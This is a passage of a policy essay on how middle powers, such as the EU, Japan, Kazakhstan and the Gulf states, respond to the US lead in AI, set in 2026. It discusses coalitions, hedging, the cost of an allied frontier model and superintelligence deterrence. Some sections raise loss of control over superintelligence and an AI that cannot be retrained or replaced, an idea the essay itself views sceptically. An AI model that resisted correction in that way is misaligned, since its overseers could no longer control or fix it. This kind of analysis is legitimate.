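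A Commission official signed the Pax Silica declaration in the United States on 23 June, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). Europeans had been without Fable 5 for eleven days and would be for another week. The EU had decided to join before the cut-off, so its entry was not a response to it, but the Commission chose not to postpone signing. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a contribution to technological sovereignty. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament never debated the declaration and that the Commission published no assessment of its effects.

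Critics would call Europe's response bandwagoning, since Europe sided with the stronger power and accepted its design for the AI industry. The EU is also set to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips under its trade agreement with the United States. The response could instead be described as hedging, because the EU joined the American group while funding alternatives to American suppliers.

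The third possible explanation is that the EU is balancing against China. In the month the EU signed Pax Silica, China tightened its exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. Pax Silica offers some protection against such pressure, and Walt's theory predicts that states will side with a stronger power against a more threatening one. France and Germany probably joined for different reasons, so perhaps no single label fits the EU. Light hedging best describes the combined result, though the EU's ties to the United States are much better developed than its own alternatives.

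Membership had grown to 24 by late June, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026), and Italy became the 25th member in July. The same report counted 35 signatories of a looser joint statement on "AI opportunity". In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology, which sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

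### Building their own

Several middle powers (advanced or regionally important states that cannot match the strongest powers alone) have begun national efforts, known as "sovereign AI", to control some of the chips, data centres, models or data their AI depends on. Some have tried to share the cost.

The EU's largest effort is a programme of "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, €20 billion of it for gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 it opened the tender for up to seven sites, offering up to €10 billion in public money, about half from the EU and the rest from national governments. It hoped for at least €20 billion more from private investors. Brookings treats this as a retreat because the public commitment fell over those eighteen months. The total would rise to €30 billion if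 the private money arrives, but that sum, about $35 billion, is roughly a twentieth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026.

The gigafactories face some of the problems that slow European defence. Governments compete over which country will host the computers and whose company will lead, so the money goes into overlapping national programmes. This looks like underbalancing, but not in Schweller's strict sense, because the United States was not an unappeasable aggressor. More modestly, EU governments want to protect themselves against losing American technology but disagree about how much to pay for that protection.

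Japan chose a narrower aim. Its Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots, factories, transport and other physical work. Sony, Honda and SoftBank are among the companies taking part in the research. Japan has decades of data from its factories, and American companies are less dominant in robotics than in general-purpose models. But Noetra plans to train its models on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are American, so a change in American export rules could delay a project meant to reduce Japan's dependence. China is also a strong competitor in robotics, having installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

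South Korea has moved fastest of the three. Its government asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure. It also runs a contest in which groups of Korean companies build general-purpose models with public support, and the weakest drop out. In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. The component was free and worked well, so the decision shows the government was willing to give up a useful component to have a model of its own. Like Japan, though, South Korea depends on Nvidia, which agreed in October 2025 to supply the government and Korean companies with more than 260,000 chips.

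Canada and Germany announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to cooperate on AI and reduce their dependence on a few suppliers. The alliance is so far the clearest case of middle powers promising to pool their efforts without the United States, but it is also one of the least costly, as it began as a declaration of intent without a joint budget. Four months after the announcement, Germany joined Pax Silica in its own right.

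These projects are mostly industrial policy with an element of insurance, and Naver's elimination is the best evidence that the insurance is real. They would count as internal and external balancing under Brooks and Wohlforth's definition only if they were a response to American power, and Japan and South Korea subsidised promising industries long before American companies led in AI. None of the projects aims to make the United States weaker, either. Layne's "economic prebalancing" is a closer fit, but he had possible challengers in mind, and all these countries are American allies.

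### Writing rules for other people's models

A government without frontier models can still regulate the ones its citizens use. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions for rules on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

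Most such rules fail Brooks and Wohlforth's test for soft balancing, though they could seem to count as soft balancing because they use law to constrain the leader's companies. Governments usually adopted them to protect people at home, and they apply to Chinese models and domestic companies too. They also do little to constrain the American lead, because they mostly govern how people use a model after an American or Chinese company has built it.

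### Kazakhstan joins both camps

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but the proposal did not win formal approval that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that Xi Jinping said AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country. For Russia or Cuba, joining probably expresses opposition to American power. Brazil has less of a quarrel with the United States and may simply want a say in the rules.

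Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both the American Pax Silica and the Chinese WAICO. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that oil makes up about half of the country's exports and the government wants AI to become an export industry, but Kazakhstan produces none of the core technology.

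The United States supplies most of that technology. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first was delayed by the wait for an American export licence. An American developer, Firebird, is a partner in a planned $10 billion data centre with 100,000 chips. Two of the main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on a model published by Meta, and Kazakh teachers use OpenAI's products. China plays a smaller part. The Chinese company 01.AI helped launch another national model, AlemLLM.

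On 14 August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. In The Jerusalem Post's version of the report, the draft warns that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that membership of Pax Silica cannot be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a group of middle powers that has nothing to do with China. The Canadian–German alliance might be an example. Officials had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece in the Astana Times. The delay may mean that Washington values Kazakhstan's critical minerals more than its exclusive loyalty, or only that officials disagree about the text.

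Kuik would readily call this hedging, since Kazakhstan avoids choosing a side and keeps several partners. Lim and Cooper might not, because joining two groups that demand almost nothing sacrifices no security. Their answer could change if the United States enforced the letter and Kazakhstan stayed in both groups, since membership would then require a sacrifice. Chang's stricter standard requires opposing policies to offset each other within one sector, and Kazakhstan's results are mixed. It could replace an American model with a Chinese one fairly easily, but it has no comparable second source of chips, where an American cut-off would hurt most.

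### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Southeast Asian governments have split between the two groups. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, which also plans an economic security zone in the Philippines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that Indonesia and Laos are among WAICO's founders. Vietnam and Brunei signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). The split roughly follows the region's alignment index, in which the Philippines leans toward the United States and Laos toward China. However, Singapore and Brunei are in different groups despite having the same score of 48.

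Malaysia has taken a middle course between the United States and China on warships and trade, but this evidently did not extend to chips that the United States wanted to control. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and her ministry withdrew the statement within a day. Two months later Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips, after US officials had complained that some were reaching China through the region.

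The Gulf states went further towards the United States, and got more for it. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as one of its first tenants. In January 2026 an American official said that members of the Pax Silica coalition, including Gulf partners, would have to meet "very specific, pretty strict standards", according to MEXC's *US will 'trust but verify' in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026). The United States later relaxed its restrictions on chip exports to the Emirates after they supported it in the conflict with Iran. This is close to what Schweller called bandwagoning for profit, though protection from Iran was also part of the bargain.

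Even these countries use Chinese models. The first version of K2 Think, which G42 developed with a university in Abu Dhabi, was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Saudi Arabia's state oil company runs a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its data centres. Singapore's national programme first based its Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages on American models, then moved to Qwen for a new version in November 2025.

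| State | Main AI chips | Models the state or its companies back or buy | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Nvidia | Its own, in development | Pax Silica |
| South Korea | Nvidia | Its own, from competing groups of companies | Pax Silica |
| Singapore | Nvidia | Sea-Lion, on American and then Chinese base models | Pax Silica |
| United Arab Emirates | Nvidia, under American licences | OpenAI's, and K2 Think, at first on a Chinese base model | Pax Silica |
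| Kazakhstan | Nvidia | National models with American and Chinese roots, and OpenAI's | Both |

All five rely on American chips but differ in where they get their models. Singapore and the Emirates use Chinese models, which they should have avoided if they were choosing partners by political loyalty. Thorough hedgers would also have bought some Chinese chips, but Huawei has had trouble making enough for China itself. The five have diversified where it is easy, which would also suit a buyer with no strategy who only wanted the cheapest good product.

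The United States has tried to make Chinese models less attractive. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to warn other countries about models that Chinese companies had trained on the output of American models, according to GMA Network. The June cut-off probably undid some of that work. Later that month Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel that growing calls for AI sovereignty would push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

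China may also prove an unreliable supplier. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Governments could keep using the versions they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the most advanced models every month.

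## Whether the same obstacles would hold back a response to an AI leader

Most middle powers have responded to the American lead in AI by buying American products, regulating them and subsidising much smaller projects of their own. No group of them has paid for a serious attempt to match the best American models. The explanations for earlier cases could all apply here, but AI changes how each of them works. Some writers also expect the opposite problem, that a rival will respond to an American lead with force.

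### The price of an allied frontier model

The most ambitious response would be for a group of democracies to build a frontier model of their own. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He wrote a few days after Washington cut off Anthropic's best models in June. He warned that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, but he trusted the order of magnitude.

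| Item | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, regions and industries that the project harms | $80 billion |
| Staff, mostly hired from American AI companies | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the coalition's existing AI companies | $25 billion |
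| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The total comes to $125 billion a year, or about a fifth of what Europe and Canada plan to spend on defence in 2026. Five American companies may spend more than five times that total this year, and Brookings notes that no coalition of middle powers could match them dollar for dollar. Leicht thinks the project could work with less money because it would not initially have to serve billions of customers.

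Free-riding should be a smaller problem than it was in NATO. An alliance that deters an attack also protects members that contribute nothing, but the owners of an AI model can refuse to let others use it. Leicht proposes selling outsiders guaranteed access on worse terms than members get. A state that stayed out would still benefit a little, since a second supplier would make American threats to withhold models less frightening for everyone.

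The project is closer to the version of the contribution model in which payments achieve nothing until they reach a high total. Leicht thinks it would be pointless for governments to take the cheaper option of supporting a "fast follower", a company that stays some months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington restricts the best models, second-best ones will not help, and if it does not, countries can import the best. This leaves out cases in between, such as the June cut-off, which lasted eighteen days and which a hospital could have got through with a model a few months old. Leicht accepts that followers weaken American leverage a little and are useful for confidential work, so his argument is strongest if a few months' lead comes to matter a great deal.

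In the threshold model, no member gains by dropping out, because the coalition would fail without it. But the United States could change this by making a better offer to just one member that the others could not do without. Leicht gives the example of Britain, which Washington might offer large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He also proposes that members pay most of their share at the start and lose it if they leave.

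In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht said that taking six months to authorise the money would add at least $100 billion to the price. By then, chips would be harder to buy, American companies would be further ahead and less willing to sell their coding agents, and the American government would be more alert to the project. Governments that had agreed on $600 billion might need $1 trillion.

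Leicht expects treasuries to refuse to fund a frontier model. A finance minister would have to borrow for a speculative project that has no obvious customers and that American pressure or angry voters could stop. Governments buy warplanes without expecting them to earn money, and he thinks they would have to see a frontier model the same way. But he says he would not launch the project yet, because he still hopes allies can secure access to American models by being useful to the United States.

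The Substack writer guywj proposes a cheaper first step in *The Future's Not Set*. Leicht's coalition would already have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, and perhaps Korean memory chips, to keep the United States selling it processors. Guywj would have the coalition use the same threat to demand access to American models, without building its own. This would need the same political agreement but not the $500 billion, and a failed attempt would still serve as a test. But such threats have a poor record. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and guywj finds that this gave the Netherlands almost no influence over American export controls. It mostly attracted more American pressure, because Washington could retaliate over security, finance or trade.

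Bego (2026) argues that high defence spending and a boom in investment in AI with both civilian and military uses may give smaller powers a chance to catch up. Governments have already approved much of this spending for other reasons, so that part does not depend on a new coalition. The spending will probably produce better drones and targeting software sooner than a general-purpose model that rivals the American ones.

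### A lead that widens during negotiations

Earlier dominant powers usually took decades to build their lead, which gave their neighbours time to argue about how to respond. An AI lead could widen faster because companies use AI to develop AI. Coding agents already write and run much of the code in the leading laboratories. A company with the best agents should build the next model sooner, and it can keep those agents from its competitors. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models.

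Followers have also learned a lot by seeing which abilities a leader's new model has and by training their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Neither method works well if the leader releases its best models only to its own government and a few trusted companies, so Leicht expects the gap between American models and those of followers to grow.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind an AI leader while falling much further behind in ability. If the ability of the best models doubles every twelve months, a follower seven months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's ability. If AI research speeds up so that ability doubles every three months, the same lag leaves the follower with about a fifth. These numbers are only illustrative, because ability has no natural unit.

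The EU took almost eighteen months to go from announcing its gigafactories to inviting bids for them. Leicht thinks his project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch, so a coalition that took eighteen months to form might have its model after about three and a half years. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that balancing becomes less likely once a leader is far enough ahead, and an AI leader could pass that point while the others were still agreeing on a budget. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* asks whether AI sovereignty is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers if advanced models can help build their successors.

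A lead might not grow this way. China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its lag has stayed at about seven months. A lead in research also takes time to matter in factories. In Leicht's example, an AI finds a better material a few months before a European AI does, but the head start matters little if any product takes 24 months to leave the production line. Leicht expects a head start to matter more once factories are automated enough to test and improve designs quickly.

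### An ally that loses access

Kuik's matrix predicts what states do from how certain they are of a threat and of a patron. In this matrix, a US ally that fears no neighbour and buys its best AI from American companies bandwagons for profit while it trusts the supply. If Washington withdraws the models, the ally becomes unsure of its patron and hedges. An ally with a dangerous neighbour starts out balancing against that neighbour with American help. If it loses its patron, the matrix predicts that it will bandwagon for security, which means giving in to the neighbour.

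That prediction looks wrong for Poland or Japan. Poland could lose access to American AI models and still count on American troops, so it would have reason to hedge over AI while continuing to balance against Russia. The matrix gives a state one position for its whole foreign policy, but here it works better applied to one sector at a time, as Chang does in defining hedging. The sectors would be harder to separate if armies came to rely on the same models, because a cut-off would then also weaken an ally's defence. In the matrix, the patron and the threat are also different powers, but a country that has just lost access to American AI may see the United States as both.

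An ally can hedge only if it has a second supplier, and a wider American lead makes hedging less useful even as it makes a cut-off more harmful. Suppose American models are worth 10 a year to a country, a Chinese substitute is worth 6, and staying ready to switch costs 1. If q is the chance of a cut-off, relying on the Americans alone is worth 10(1 − q) on average, and hedging is worth 10(1 − q) + 6q − 1. Hedging is better when q is above one in six. If the American lead grows until the substitute is worth only 2, hedging is better only when q is above one half, and with no substitute it is never better.

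Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that in June 2026, the day after the American order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an AI model that anyone may download and run. This meant there was a second supplier of AI models, but most countries have no comparable fallback for advanced chips.

Diplomacy can only partly make up for this. Tran finds that South Korea, Singapore and India keep their options open by delaying decisions, aligning with one side on selected issues and mediating between rival sets of rules. These methods can influence how the world governs AI, but they would not replace an AI model that a government had lost access to.

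### Four options and one threat

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for countries that cannot lead in AI but want to keep some control over it.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialise | Controls one part of the AI supply chain that others need | The Netherlands, through ASML | It has to guess which part will matter and keep foreign buyers from taking it over |
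| Align | Commits to the United States or China in return for access | The United Arab Emirates | It is exposed if the superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, computing power and rules with other middle powers | The EU | Members have to trust one another and enforce common discipline |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with some national capacity | Japan and Singapore | It is expensive to run and may make every supplier suspicious |

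Chatham House's example of hedging shows how broad the term can be. Japan relies on American chips, cloud services and frontier models, and adds Japanese telecoms companies and language models. This protects Japan against some failures but does not give it a second source of frontier AI, so by the calculation above it is a fairly weak hedge.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, has a more confrontational plan. The United States needs its allies to compete with China, so he argues that they should help it and insist on the same commercial access to frontier models as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refuses, he thinks they should be willing to turn to China, and even to sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that they now send to the United States. He does not recommend that middle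 powers build their own frontier models.

Davidson's plan combines Chatham House's second strategy with a credible threat to leave. Chatham House also advises aligned countries to put the terms in writing and keep a way out, but mainly as a precaution, while Davidson wants to use the way out as leverage. His plan also differs from hedging as Kuik describes it. Hedgers usually keep quiet about their precautions to avoid offending anyone, but a bargaining threat works only if Washington notices it.

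The threat would probably be least credible from the states whose chip industries matter most. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold some of the most valuable parts of the chip supply chain, but they also have the most to fear from a stronger China. American officials could reasonably doubt that Taiwan would ever supply China with better chips. The Netherlands is further away, but it relies on the United States for protection against Russia, China's partner. Davidson concedes that his proposal is far outside what politicians would now consider, but expects that to change as governments realise what powerful AI means for their security.

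Leicht prefers a friendlier bargain, in which a country would offer American AI companies a large data centre, ideally a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years, and ask in return for access to any model they sell in the United States. He would have the country sign with the companies instead of the US government, because American negotiators brought food standards into a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington on their partners' behalf.

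Leicht admits that equal access would not have helped in June, because Americans lost the models too. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, also cited a Wired report that the government had acted partly because Anthropic had given its Mythos model to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. If that is right, an agreement with a company in an allied country helped trigger the cut-off.

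### Ministries, voters and rulers

A year before the cut-off, Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* blamed the weak response on governments' failure to understand how fast AI was improving. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers that determined how many advanced American chips they could buy. India was in the second tier, and the EU's members were split between tiers, which threatened their joint projects. Leicht found almost no reaction from national leaders. The exception was the United Arab Emirates, which negotiated a chip deal with the Trump administration that the old rules would not have allowed.

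Leicht did not expect a wake-up call, because countries that fall behind in AI would become worse off gradually. The cut-off in June 2026 was about as close to one as he could have wished for, but the G7 leaders mostly responded by asking for access. In Schweller's terms, leaders had come closer to agreeing on the problem but still had not agreed on a remedy. Ignorance had therefore been only part of the obstacle, and Leicht now puts more weight on money and political will.

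Ministries would also disagree with one another. A digital ministry may want a national model, but the treasury would have to borrow for it, the defence ministry may worry about losing American intelligence, and the trade ministry may expect tariffs. Leicht would have each member appoint a senior official, with a team of specialists, to liaise between its government and the project. He also sets aside $80 billion to limit opposition at home, through payments to districts that host data centres and help with electricity bills. That is about a sixth of the budget, and more than the officials and their teams would cost.

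A ruler who fears his own citizens or officers could come to want AI from a foreign patron. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that security forces in fragile regions, including parts of Latin America, could entrench abuses by leaving judgements to opaque systems. David's theory of omnibalancing suggests that a ruler who once wanted police trainers might now want software that identifies protest organisers, and that a supplier could win his cooperation quite cheaply. The article gives no actual case, so this remains a guess.

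Even if the guess is right, the ruler might not choose the United States as his patron. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon restricted the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance, according to Fried (2026), and a company that imposes such terms on its own government may impose them on others. An open-weight Chinese model comes without that supervision, and no patron can withdraw it. Egypt's dependence on Soviet spare parts eventually gave Moscow a hold over Cairo, but a ruler who has downloaded a model depends much less on its makers. Rulers of this kind would have little interest in a coalition against the AI leader, but they would not be reliable followers either.

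### The Vassal's Wager

Some AI researchers think that AI will eventually become superintelligent, meaning vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that the first state to control such a system could dominate all the others. A middle power that believed this but could not compete might side with one superpower and hope it wins. Critics call this strategy the "Vassal's Wager".

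The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and then respects the independence of an ally it no longer needs. If, for illustration, the chances were 60, 80, 80 and 60 percent, each given that the earlier conditions had held, the wager would succeed about 23 percent of the time. The argument also assumes that access to the best AI outweighs every other source of power, and that the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI has taken over most AI research. If progress stalls before that, population, industry and nuclear weapons would continue to matter, and an ally would keep more of its bargaining power.

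The low odds are a stronger argument against the race than against taking a side. A neutral country would suffer just as much if a superpower lost control of its AI or started a nuclear war. Taking a side mainly affects the last condition, how the winner treats the country, and perhaps slightly the first. For a state that cannot influence the race, bandwagoning could be the least bad choice.

The researchers who named the wager accept that a middle power can do little alone, and propose that many of them act together through a treaty. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. States that pursued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, up to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect only when its signatories represented at least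 20 percent of both the world's economy and its population.

This threshold addresses the fear of going first, since no country has to confront a superpower until many others are bound to do the same. But it is hard to reach. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea together have fewer than a tenth of the world's people, so the treaty would also need India, which has more than a sixth, or many poorer countries with little say over chips. Its members would also have to threaten sanctions against the country many of them rely on for defence. The EU gave way over tariffs in 2025 partly to protect American support for Ukraine, so it is hard to imagine the same governments threatening a full embargo.

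The superpowers might join a treaty banning superintelligence out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to show that a ban can serve a state's interest if its leaders think the harm from losing control would outweigh the benefits of supremacy. A ban is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller and when states doubt that superintelligence is possible. The widening lead that makes a middle-power project difficult would therefore make a treaty difficult too.

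### Rivals that might do too much

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the strongest rivals of an AI leader to resist it rather than underbalance. They argue that if one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first covertly and, as a last resort, with military strikes. Because every state can foresee this, they expect that none would race for dominance. They compare the result to nuclear deterrence and call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

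Sabotage avoids most of the obstacles that hold back a coalition. A single state can carry it out for every state that fears the leader, without partners, a shared budget or years of construction. The others would free-ride on the attack, but that would not prevent it. The prediction that middle powers will do too little is therefore compatible with the prediction that one nuclear-armed rival will do too much.

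*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives some support to this fear. In a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, players whose states had fallen behind frequently started a conflict to stop an adversary from locking in its dominance. Players do not suffer the consequences of a war they start, so the game is better evidence that people think of this option than that governments would take it.

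In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, divides the argument into three steps. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the rival.

| Step | Main objection | Delaney's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | Even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of China's nuclear weapons | About 70% |
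| China then delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | China may fear escalation, hope to catch up, or find no clear point at which to act | About 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | It may think China is bluffing, or protect its data centres and carry on | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney treats the steps as largely independent, but the calculation is valid without that assumption because he estimates each probability assuming the earlier steps hold. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot hope to catch up.

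History suggests that 25 percent may be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, although it was far stronger than China. It did sabotage and later bomb Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. If China attacked American data centres, a weaker nuclear power would be attacking a stronger one, which is much riskier than either of those cases. Secret interference with software is easier to imagine, since states already hack one another regularly, but it is less likely to delay the leader by six months.

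### How a leader could reassure others

If fear would drive a rival to attack, the leader could try to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI made that easy. This is Walt's advice to American governments, applied to a much larger imbalance of power.

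They argue that a promise that binds the United States today may not bind it once AI has made it far stronger, because the penalties for breaking it will look small beside the gains. They add that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds once domination is within reach.

Making a sacrifice to reassure rivals does not solve the first problem. Suppose that dominating its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that giving up 20 would stop the rivals from attacking early. The aggressive leader would gladly give up 20 to gain 100, so the rivals still can't tell which kind of leader they face. A deposit that the leader loses only if it breaks its promise works better, but if the deposit is 20, the aggressive leader still comes out 80 ahead by breaking the promise. The deposit has to be worth more than 100, and the more powerful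 AI becomes, the larger it has to be.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Rivals would still have to verify that the models behaved as promised and that no secret models existed, and the methods for this are at an early stage.

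Davidson proposes a similar idea from the allies' side. If bargaining for access fails, he wants middle powers to insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help crush them. He acknowledges that this promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain or replace the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Few governments would accept that, and most allies should not want them to.

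Partial reassurance may be enough to keep an adversary from attacking. Patell and Guest think restraint would be hard to prove if an adversary were certain that the United States would soon be able to dominate it. A more realistic adversary would doubt whether such dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it and whether it would use it. Each doubt lowers the amount of reassurance needed.

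### What is new about an AI lead

Companies hold most of the American lead in AI, and they want foreign customers. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), pointed out in June that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, and that the industry's spending on data centres assumes a worldwide market. Arms manufacturers have had less reason to sell their government's most advanced weapons to everyone. AI companies also sometimes disagree with their government. According to Fried, Anthropic refused a Pentagon request in early 2026 to let the military use its model for any lawful purpose.

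This should reassure allies somewhat, though the government overrode the companies' interest in selling with a single letter in June. It reassures rivals less. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

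An AI lead is also hard to see. Britain could count German battleships before 1914, but a government today cannot easily tell how good the models inside an American laboratory are, and it will know even less if companies stop releasing the best ones. Allies may therefore notice a dangerous lead too late, or rivals might overestimate one and attack a project that was no threat to them.

Finally, other countries gain from using the leader's product. A German factory can use an American model the day it goes on sale, whereas France's neighbours gained nothing from improvements to Napoleon's army. Davidson expects superintelligence, by default, to make the United States so dominant that it might produce 99 percent of the world's output, but he hopes that access to frontier AI could be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant. Much of the value of AI might go to whoever owns the factories,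 expertise and customer relationships it needs, and most of those are outside the United States. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) concludes that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to use. Levy and Thompson similarly found that other states often joined sea powers for the trade they offered. If these gains last, importing AI is a good policy and other countries have little reason to balance against the leader.

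Whether they last depends partly on who would lose more from a break. Davidson argues that heavy use protects a country, because cutting off a big customer is expensive. But a country that buys 2 percent of an American company's output would cost the company only 2 percent of its sales by leaving, and could lose much of its own banking or medical system if the company cut it off. Heavier use increases both losses, but the customer's is much larger. The imbalance shrinks when customers act together, since a group of allies that bought 40 percent of the output could do the company real harm. Bargaining jointly over access would be much cheaper than building a frontier model, but governments would still have to turn down any separate offers Washington made them.
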